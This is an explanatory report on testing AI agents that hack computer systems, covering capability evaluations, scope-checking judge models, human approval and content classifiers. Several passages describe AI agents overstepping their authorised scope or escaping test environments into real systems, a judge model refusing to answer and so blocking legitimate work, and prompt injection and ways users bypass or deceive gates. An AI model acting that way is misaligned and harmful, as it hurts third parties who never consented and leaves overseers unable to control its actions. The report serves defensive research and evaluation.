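# Testing AI agents that can break into computer systems: safeguards, detection and what to publish

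## What offensive-capability testing is and why it needs safeguards

Offensive-capability testing measures how well an AI system can break into computers. A tester gives the system a target, such as a simulated company network or a piece of real software, and records how far the system gets. AI laboratories, government institutes, security firms and academics run these tests, mainly because attackers can use the same AI systems. The practice grew out of penetration testing and shares much of its vocabulary.

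### From penetration tests to agents

In a penetration test, an organisation has people attack its own systems to find weak points before a criminal does. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes this from a vulnerability assessment, which is usually automatic and doesn't exploit the weaknesses it finds. A penetration tester also exploits weaknesses, which means using them to get something the owner never meant to allow, such as another user's files. Permission separates this from crime. The client and tester agree on a scope, which sets out the systems and data the tester may access and the techniques they may use.

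An offensive cyber agent is an AI model, equipped with tools, that chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in. It takes over work that penetration testers do themselves. They have long used software such as Nessus, which scans machines for known weaknesses, and Metasploit, which supplies ready-made exploits, but a person still picks the target, reads the output and decides what to try next.

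Such an agent has three parts. The model, today a large language model, reads a description of the situation and proposes an action. The tools, such as a scanner, a command line or a web browser, carry out the action. The harness is the software around the model. It runs each proposed action through a tool, returns the result to the model as text, and repeats until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of budget. Because actions go through the harness, it is an obvious place for a guardrail, which is any measure that stops or limits an agent's action before it takes effect.

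Users can swap an agent's model and keep its harness. Happe and Cito built an academic penetration-testing agent called cochise. Happe and colleagues report that its success rates rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the stronger models that came out around November 2025. A test result therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and harness, and it can go out of date even if the harness stays the same.

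The goal of automating hacking predates language models. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2016 contest in Las Vegas run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Programs in the contest found, exploited and patched flaws without human help, but they handled only a few file formats and classes of flaw, and their methods didn't carry over to ordinary networks. By 2025 those limits had largely gone. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic to attack roughly thirty targets, automating 80 to 90 percent of the work.

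### Who runs the tests and what the results decide

Laboratories test their own models before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how much can hang on the result. The company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a top level for cybersecurity called Critical. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no person involved, it can find flaws in many critical systems that are in real use and hardened against attack, and build working zero-day exploits for them at every level of severity. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)
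- It can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at this level, after running benchmarks and having experts direct it at a hardened browser and operating system. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to give a small group of testers first access to the most advanced cyber functions.

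Companies that test their own models have an interest in the results, which is one good reason for outsiders to test them as well. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists two uses for this work: AISI's findings help developers strengthen their safeguards, and government experts, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), coordinate on the security risks. The NCSC also advises the public. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, its response to AISI's newest results, the NCSC warns that frontier models change "the risk calculus for all organisations". In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI capabilities for the government.

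Laboratories also bring in security firms such as Irregular, which tests OpenAI's models and reports the zero-days it finds to the parties affected. Academics such as Happe and Cito build and publish their own agents, usually with the stated aim of preparing defenders. Some of this testing is also becoming a legal duty. Happe and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as requiring makers of general-purpose models to evaluate cyber capabilities before release.

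### Why testers switch safeguards off

If an agent fails to get into a test network while the model's normal protections are running, the tester may not be able to tell whether it couldn't get in or declined to try.

Of those protections, refusals and classifiers matter most here. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, as it was trained to. A classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks harmful requests or outputs. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's protections, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. If the two models refused at these rates during a break-in test, their scores would partly reflect how often they refused, and the more capable model could easily score lower.

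A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, so it often runs with safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) gives this reason for lowering them in some outside tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. A propensity test instead measures what a model tends to do when it has the chance, such as leaving its permitted scope when a task proves too hard.

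The score without safeguards also matters because attackers get past some safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose files are public, so that it runs outside the maker's control) can remove its protections. In mid-2026 AISI found that the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months. If the gap stays about that size, the score a laboratory's model gets without safeguards today is a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to run fairly soon.

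The method has two drawbacks. First, the scores don't describe the product the public uses, which readers often miss. Second, the tester is running a very capable attacker in-house with some of its safeguards removed. In July 2026, agents in several such tests reached real systems outside the intended boundary.

### What agents could do in late 2026

The strongest public result dates from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent must break into without human help. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours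 and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none rated Elite. Leading models scored near zero on Irregular's expert-level challenges until the middle of 2025. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

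Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the Zero Energy result. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the agents more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so the runs are better evidence of how well agents move through a network than of how well they break in from outside. The lack of defenders is probably the most important limit, because progress looks slowest in stealth, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. AISI describes its results as a lower bound on what the agents can do.

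AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which depends on attacks against hardened targets, but Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". They can both be right, since a carefully designed company network is easier to attack than the hardest products on Irregular's list. But the threshold leaves a lot of room for judgement about what counts as "hardened".

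### What sets agents apart from older tools

Agents need safeguards that Nessus and Metasploit never had, and their high capability is only part of the reason. Happe and colleagues argue that agents are also indeterminate in their behaviour, their impact and their users.

Two Nessus scans of the same machine give more or less the same output, but two runs of an AI agent may take quite different routes because a language model's output is partly a matter of chance. The agent's explanation afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model may make up reasons for an action it has already taken. The agent's builder also doesn't fully control the model. A supplier can upgrade the model after the agent is released, giving the agent abilities that the builder never tested.

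An agent's impact is also open-ended, unlike that of a traditional exploit, which targets one flaw in one product. The agent's builder gives it a general goal and a set of tools, which Happe and colleagues liken to teaching students a method. The agent's actions then depend on what it encounters, including text written by strangers. For example, a web page can contain hidden instructions to attack another site, and an agent that scans the page may follow them, which is known as prompt injection.

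Nobody knows how many people use these agents or how skilled they are. Breaking into networks used to take long training, during which people also learned the ethics of the trade. Plain-language instructions and a pay-as-you-go account now replace part of that training. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gives some evidence of the effect, reporting that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, some of them using agent software written for red teaming (authorised mock attacks). The NCSC also noted that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. So far, AI seems to have changed the speed, scale and cost of attacks more than what attackers can break.

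Happe and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three properties is new by itself. A fuzzer, a program that bombards software with odd inputs until something fails, is unpredictable in what it will discover, but it takes serious infrastructure to run and produces only a list of findings. Nessus can have unpredictable and possibly catastrophic effects on the delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can get at that equipment, and a tester there works under agreed rules. Metasploit made exploits available to many more people, but it offers a curated set and the operator chooses the target. Each of these tools lacked one limit but kept the others. Happe and colleagues argue that agents lack all three, so no remaining limit can compensate, and that as far as they know this was not true of any earlier class of offensive tool.

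This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it seems broadly right. Its weakest part is the claim about users, because a laboratory that keeps its model on its own servers can decide who gets the dangerous functions. Happe and colleagues recommend that makers of such models check who their customers are. If those checks worked well, the full argument would apply mainly to open-weight models, but the laboratories' own reports of misuse suggest that the checks sometimes fail.

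Given this argument, we can also see safeguards as attempts to restore the missing bounds. Refusals, classifiers and limits in the harness narrow what an agent will do. Containment, the technical barriers that keep a test from reaching outside systems, limits the impact. Verified access, which means fewer blocks for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, narrows the set of users. Detection, noticing that an agent is attacking or has left its scope, is for when the other measures fail.

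### How to score a safeguard

Classifiers and detectors can raise false alarms and miss real cases. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 sessions, 20 of which are attacks. It raises 25 alarms, and 15 of them are correct. Precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%, which gives an F1 of about 67%. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 98% of the sessions correctly.

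These numbers also depend on how rare attacks are. If the same detector screens 100,000 sessions that include 20 attacks, at the same error rates it raises about 1,000 false alarms and 15 correct ones, so its precision drops below 2%. A good score on a test set with many attacks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a live service.

The remaining questions are which safeguards work against agents as capable as those AISI and Irregular tested, and which findings testers should publish, given that attackers will read them too.

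## How a permitted test is told apart from an attack

Authorisation is permission to access a system within an agreed scope, given by someone with the right to give it, usually the owner. A penetration test and a break-in can involve exactly the same steps, so a safeguard meant to allow the test and stop the break-in needs information about the permission as well as the steps.

### The same action against two targets

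*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) describes the line between a permitted test and an attack as a matter "of law and contract". Suppose a bakery hires a tester to find out whether anyone can get into its ordering site by guessing passwords. The tester's agent has permission to guess passwords there. If it also guesses passwords on a florist's site at the same hosting company, the technique is the same, but the florist never agreed to it, so in most countries this is a crime.

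A fixed list of forbidden actions can't separate a permitted test from an attack. Banning password guessing would block the bakery's test, and allowing it would leave the florist unprotected. A list of permitted addresses works better and is worth having, but often only some actions on a single system are in scope. In one ScopeBench task, the agent gets an ordinary staff account on a helpdesk site and has to find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The client wants the agent to try reading the ticket, but changing the ticket's owner is out of scope, even though it happens on the same server under the same account.

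Permission can also change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents fifty scenarios, each with one operation, such as a refund, and four versions of the evidence about who may carry it out. Two versions make the operation lawful and two make it forbidden, for example because someone has withdrawn the permission. A guardrail that allows everything or blocks everything therefore gets half of them wrong. Qwen3Guard, which judges requests by whether their content looks harmful, allowed all 80 lawful requests in the test set and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other guardrails, which received the authorisation rules, got all 160 right. Current models can therefore apply permissions when given complete and tidy evidence, but real engagements often don't supply it.

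Who gives permission also matters. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human penetration testers working with language models, describes a model that offered several options, one of which was to test a network outside the agreed scope. The tester chose that option, and the model treated the choice as authorisation and continued even after recognising that the network was not in the agreed scope. But a tester can't extend a client's permission by choosing an option the model offers. In another session, the model found an extra subnet and tested it without asking anyone.

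### Checking an action before it runs

Pre-execution gating puts a check between the agent's decision and its effect. It works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command or a web request, and the harness holds it.
2. The harness gives a second model, the judge, a set of standing rules, the proposed action and some amount of context. The context may include the user's request and what the agent has done so far.
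3. The judge accepts or rejects the action. It is usually cheaper than the agent's model, and it can stay the same when the user swaps in a newer agent.
4. If the judge accepts, the harness runs the action and adds the result to the agent's history.
5. If the judge rejects, the harness tells the agent to propose something else or passes the decision to a person.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate of this kind in the company's coding agent. Actions that only read files skip the judge. For most others, the judge first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks again, reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%. After three blocks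 in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the action as dangerous. But it wrongly treated something the user had said earlier, such as a vague request to tidy up, as consent. The hard part is working out what the user's permission covers.

There are three main alternatives to gating. The simplest is to review the agent's record after it has finished. The reviewer sees everything, including how each action turned out, but by then the agent has already accessed the florist's site. Sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated copy where it can do no lasting harm, avoids that problem and suits laboratory tests. Most paid penetration tests can't use sandboxing because a client's live network is usually private and often impossible to copy. The last alternative is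 to have a person approve each action.

### Why human approval fails

Human approval is probably the safest option for a handful of decisions, but an agent can ask for hundreds of approvals in a session. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem willing to object when they stop and read.

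Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The gate blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked only 6 that the gate had allowed. Requiring an ordinary user's routine approval as well as the gate's would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

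There is reason to discount this somewhat, because Anthropic sells the product and was explaining a decision to make the gate the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and a professional personally liable for a client's network would probably read more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to discount. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, although the stakes were equally low throughout.

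*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful user had little basis for a decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than trust. A system that learns a user's preferences from past approvals may therefore learn the wrong ones. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another method, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

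*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automated reviewer over which users had little or no control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It makes sense for the gate to handle most actions and for people to review the few that deserve attention, provided the gate is accurate enough to keep that number small.

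### ScopeJudge

The evidence so far comes mostly from coding agents, but *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, July 2026) measured how accurate a gate can be on penetration testing. The study used 100 recorded runs in which agents built on five different models attempted the ScopeBench tasks, which are designed to tempt agents to leave their scope. The runs contained 4,897 tool calls, each of which is one proposed action.

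Five professional penetration testers labelled every call as in or out of scope, seeing everything the agent had seen and written up to that point. By majority vote, about 377 of the calls (7.7%) were violations. All five testers agreed on 88.1% of the calls, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers scored each tester against the majority of the other four, the average F1 was 0.78. This is a reasonable standard for a judge because it is about how well one expert predicts the rest.

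Eight models then judged every call with five different amounts of context:

- the standing rules and the proposed call only
- the user's request as well
- the agent's earlier calls as well
- summaries of what those calls returned as well
- the full record, including the agent's own reasoning

With only the standing rules, the median judge caught about 2 of the 377 violations, a recall of 0.005. Once the judges could see the user's request, recall rose to between 0.60 and 0.94. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that scope "lives in the request" and that no policy written in advance can replace it. The conclusion is right, but the near-zero figure makes the case look stronger than it is, because the standing rules mostly told the judge to enforce the user's instruction, which it couldn't see. A judge given concrete prohibitions would probably have caught some violations, but still couldn't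 have told the bakery from the florist.

The best F1 was 0.66, from the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with the full record, well short of the experts' 0.78. F1 also doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, which is the number a client would care about most. That number is 1 − recall, multiplied by 377. Precision is used to work out the number of false alarms. The table gives both numbers for four of the forty combinations.

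| Judge and context | Precision | Recall | Violations that pass, of about 377 | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, rules only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 377 | about 5 | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | 0.501 | 0.872 | about 48 | about 327 | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2, full record | 0.529 | 0.862 | about 52 | about 289 | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | 0.386 | 0.942 | about 22 | about 565 | $4.20 |

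Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2, given the request and earlier calls, where cost matters, and Opus 4.8, given the request but not the earlier calls, only where a missed violation would do serious damage. The Opus gate still lets through about one violation for every five runs, and the GLM gate about one for every two. Neither is a guarantee, and in this work one wrong action can breach a contract. An average run had 49 calls, of which the GLM gate would flag six or seven and the Opus gate about nine. If a person had to review each flagged call, approval fatigue could well return, so it makes sense to let the agent try another route first, as Anthropic's system does.

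More context did not always help. For GLM-5.2, adding the earlier calls raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.64, but the full record added only another 0.02 and nearly doubled the cost. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the earlier calls cut recall from 0.81 to 0.43. Anthropic found that its own gate also did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. The company guesses that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its actions favourably.

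These numbers may not carry over to real engagements. The tasks were built to tempt agents, so violations were probably much more common than they would be in ordinary work. If violations were ten times rarer, at 0.77% of calls, and the GLM gate in the table's second row made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall from 50% to about 9%, or about ten false alarms for each real one. The researchers also replayed recorded runs, so blocking a call never changed what the agent did next. In a live run, the agent might have stopped after the first rejection or kept looking for a way past it. The tasks all involved web applications, and each combination ran only once, so small differences between judges may be noise.

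The bigger gap is that no agent in the study was trying to fool the judge. The target system controls the results of earlier calls, and the agent can use its reasoning to argue its own case, so either could be used to win the judge's approval. The first two amounts of context include neither, which is a reason besides cost to prefer them.

Anthropic's tests of its own gate provide a little of the missing evidence. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the gate missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with the gate on. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the permission checks bypassed, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

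### When nobody has written the scope down

Every request in ScopeJudge stated what was off limits, but real requests often don't. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the gates in three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on routine maintenance jobs. In one job, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the gate approves.

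The three gates approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. The main problem seems to be missing information rather than weak judges, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger judges didn't fix this. In the Codex gate, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 violations, while the usual one missed 77. In the Claude Code gate, a stronger model missed 1 of 24, while the usual one missed 10, but it had refused to answer every time the gate asked it for a reasoned decision, and the product treats a refusal as a block. For the same reason, it blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks.

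Jing and colleagues ran into the same problem in their tests. When they asked one small model to give its decision in an elaborate format, it failed to return a usable answer for about 120 of 160 requests. Each failure stopped the operation, so the guardrail looked strict even though it had judged few of the requests. Reports of how many bad actions a guardrail stopped should also include how many good ones it let through.

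Writing the scope down did help. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which component. On the same recorded actions, the gates' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions too. When the agents repeated the jobs with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A busy client's version would be worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

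Some errors remained even with complete rules. The Codex gate rates an action's authorisation and its risk separately. In one run it approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, nearly always because they seemed small or reversible. This may be tolerable in a coding assistant, but a penetration test must stay within what was authorised, and even a brief, harmless look around the florist's site is unauthorised.

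In ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues gave eight models a written scope, and the models still broke it in 558 of 1,440 runs. The best model kept to its scope in 86.7% of runs and the worst in 34.4%. Rewriting the same limits as a formal set of rules made no consistent difference. The 384 runs gave a more encouraging result, probably because their maintenance jobs could be finished within scope, while every ScopeBench task can be finished only by breaking the rules. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat their violation rates as an upper bound. A written scope seems to prevent most of the violations that come from not knowing the limits, but to work much less well when the limits keep an agent from reaching its goal, which is when gating matters most.

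Penetration testing standards are starting to require both. OWASP, a foundation that issues free security guidance, published its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS) in 2026. The standard's first requirement is that a testing platform specify and validate its rules of engagement. Of its 173 requirements, 26 concern scope enforcement and 19 concern human oversight. Even the lowest tier requires that a platform will not test outside its scope and that an operator can stop it immediately. There is no certification body, and vendors may assess themselves, so a claim of conformance is about as reliable as the evidence supplied with it.

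### Which parts of an agent have guardrails

A gate on actions protects one part of an agent. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys the protections in 20 published penetration-testing agents, 9 of them single agents and 11 multi-agent teams. It sorts guardrails into six categories, from the model's training to its use of tools. The table merges the two training categories.

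| Component | What a guardrail there would do | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning | Keep poisoned data and hidden behaviour out of the model | All 20 rely on the model's maker and can't check its work |
| Inputs and outputs during use | Catch hostile instructions and unsafe responses | In all 20, the model's safety filters conflict with the agent's offensive purpose |
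| Memory and retrieved documents | Check where stored knowledge came from | Unverified in 13, not applicable to the other 7 |
| Messages between agents | Check who sent a message and whether to trust it | No such check in any of the 11 teams |
| Tools and execution | Check an action's meaning and authorisation before it runs | Ambiguous commands can reach execution in all 20 |

Researchers have proposed defences for every row, including several that check tool calls before they run, but each defence tends to protect only its own component. An attack that enters through a poisoned document, spreads through a message to another agent and ends in a command involves three components. A check at the last step could still catch the command, whatever caused it, which is the best argument for putting one there. It would do worse against a series of actions that are harmful only in combination, because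 it evaluates them one at a time. A check that also covers the earlier calls has a better chance of detecting such a series.

Dev T Y and Nath based the survey's ratings on published descriptions of the agents and didn't attack any of them. An agent might have protections that its paper never mentions, and an apparent weakness might be hard to exploit. Some designs also reduce the risk in other ways. PentestGPT, for instance, has a person check actions before they run. Still, it is striking that checks for authorisation before using a tool are weak or missing throughout the survey, since they are the most basic requirement of the trade.

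### Accidents and misuse

But the harness usually runs on the user's own computer, so a malicious user can delete the gate. With an open-source agent this requires editing the code, while with a commercial one changing a setting may be enough. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, though most of those users are presumably honest and just want to save time.

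The objection is correct, and it applies even if the attacker doesn't delete the gate. A gate like those in ScopeJudge takes the scope from the user's request. An attacker can write that the florist's site is in scope, and the gate will then keep the agent on that site. A better judge doesn't help, because the scope it was given is false.

So scope controls prevent accidents by honest users but do not stop misuse. Anthropic's list of the threats its gate is meant to address matches this. It includes overeager agents, agents that make honest mistakes, agents hijacked by hostile text and models that pursue goals of their own, but not malicious users. Although hijacking involves an attacker, the user is a victim of it and has good reason to keep the gate on.

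Preventing accidents still matters. When a tester's agent strays, it harms a third party who never agreed to the risk, and the tester may face legal consequences. The evaluation agents that reached real systems in July 2026 were also working for people who wanted them to stay inside the test environment. For honest users, the practical danger is that the gate becomes annoying. Jing and colleagues point out that people who are repeatedly denied by mistake may disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions, so false alarms are also a safety problem.

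A control can stop misuse only if it runs where the user can't disable it. The provider of a hosted model can run classifiers on its own servers, but the maker of an open-weight model doesn't have that option. Customers of a hosted penetration-testing service can't remove its permission check, but they can lie about which systems they own. The check therefore protects outsiders only if the company confirms permission with the target's owner before the agent starts.

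## Blocking requests by their content

Refusals and classifiers are the main controls that users of a hosted model can't switch off. Both have to rely on the content of the conversation, but attackers and defenders often type the same things.

### Where the two safeguards sit

A refusal comes from the model itself and reaches the user as an ordinary reply, so the user can add context and ask again. The drawback is that the maker must retrain the model to change what it refuses.

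A classifier is separate, so the provider can retrain it or make it stricter without touching the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains how one such system works. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strict cyber classifiers, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users. A request to Fable passes through these steps:

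1. A probe, which is a small detector, reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). It screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the escalated conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together decide whether to block.
3. After a block, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

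The probe presumably goes first because running a second language model over every conversation would be expensive. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated red teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of being refused outright, but the blocking applies very widely. In Anthropic's cyber capability tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. For much offensive security work, Fable users are therefore using Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards.

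### What Anthropic blocks

When Anthropic restored public access to the earlier Fable 5 in July 2026, it published a four-category list of what its classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, tampering with logs, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, guessing passwords | Block |
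| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The second row covers all penetration testing. Anthropic acknowledges that professionals do this work every day, but it planned to block such requests until it had better ways to limit access to trusted people.

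Many of the blocks in the last two rows are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A request passes only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra false alarms to annoy people.

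Searching for flaws was the hardest activity to classify. In July, Anthropic aimed to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. This makes sense in principle, because a flaw that any model can find gives an attacker little that is new. But the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* also pointed out in October 2026 that a block can itself signal that a flaw is present.

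Fable 5.1 came with a simpler rule in September. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often don't. A classifier can apply the rule fairly easily because it only has to recognise the kind of file, but the rule also shuts out honest researchers who study products whose source code is private.

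### How the line moved during 2026

In April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with new cyber guardrails and a way for professionals to apply for an exemption. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes triggering the guardrails that month by asking Anthropic's coding agent about new configuration options in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. He received an error message with a link to the application form.

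Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with its larger safety margin. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had got into the safety margin but no further. Anthropic still trained a new classifier before restoring access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

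That episode helps explain why the safeguards were so strict. One reported miss, apparently minor, contributed to almost three weeks offline, while a great many false alarms led mostly to complaints. A provider facing those consequences will tend to block too much.

Later changes instead reduced blocking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that in November, Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60% compared with Fable 5.1. If the two reductions compound, those users would see about a sixth as many blocks as with Fable 5. This is a rough guess at best, because the first figure covers only some users and the second comes from early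 testing across three products.

Fewer blocked requests don't necessarily mean that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Some of the drop may come from allowing work that used to be forbidden, such as searching source code, and a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. Penetration testing and exploit generation remain blocked.

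### Why most alarms are false

Malicious requests are probably a tiny share of what a large provider receives, which keeps a classifier's precision low. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives one million requests, 100 of which are malicious. Its classifier flags 95% of the malicious requests (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

- It catches 95 of the 100 malicious requests and misses 5.
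- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is about 10,000.
- Its precision is 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%.

The provider therefore blocks about 105 harmless requests for every malicious one. Perfect recall would barely help, since it would block only five more malicious requests. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000, for half of the blocked requests to be malicious.

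Wrongly blocking 105 requests to stop one serious attack may still be worthwhile if a wrong block only means that a slightly weaker model answers a coding question. The bigger problem is that the false alarms don't fall evenly across users. If security work made up 5% of the million requests and drew all of the false alarms, defenders would have about one request in five blocked, and no one else would be wrongly blocked. Even at the average rate of 1%, an agent that makes 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once, if the blocks are independent.

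SecurityBrief Asia reported at launch that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions rather than requests, includes correct blocks, and averages over users who never ask about security, so it isn't a false-positive rate. In SecurityBrief US, a practitioner called it a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and added that his team's tests had produced significantly more blocks on legitimate security prompts. His experience and Anthropic's figure can both be right, since they measure different things.

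### The Hugging Face responders

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. The responders wanted language models to help them reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

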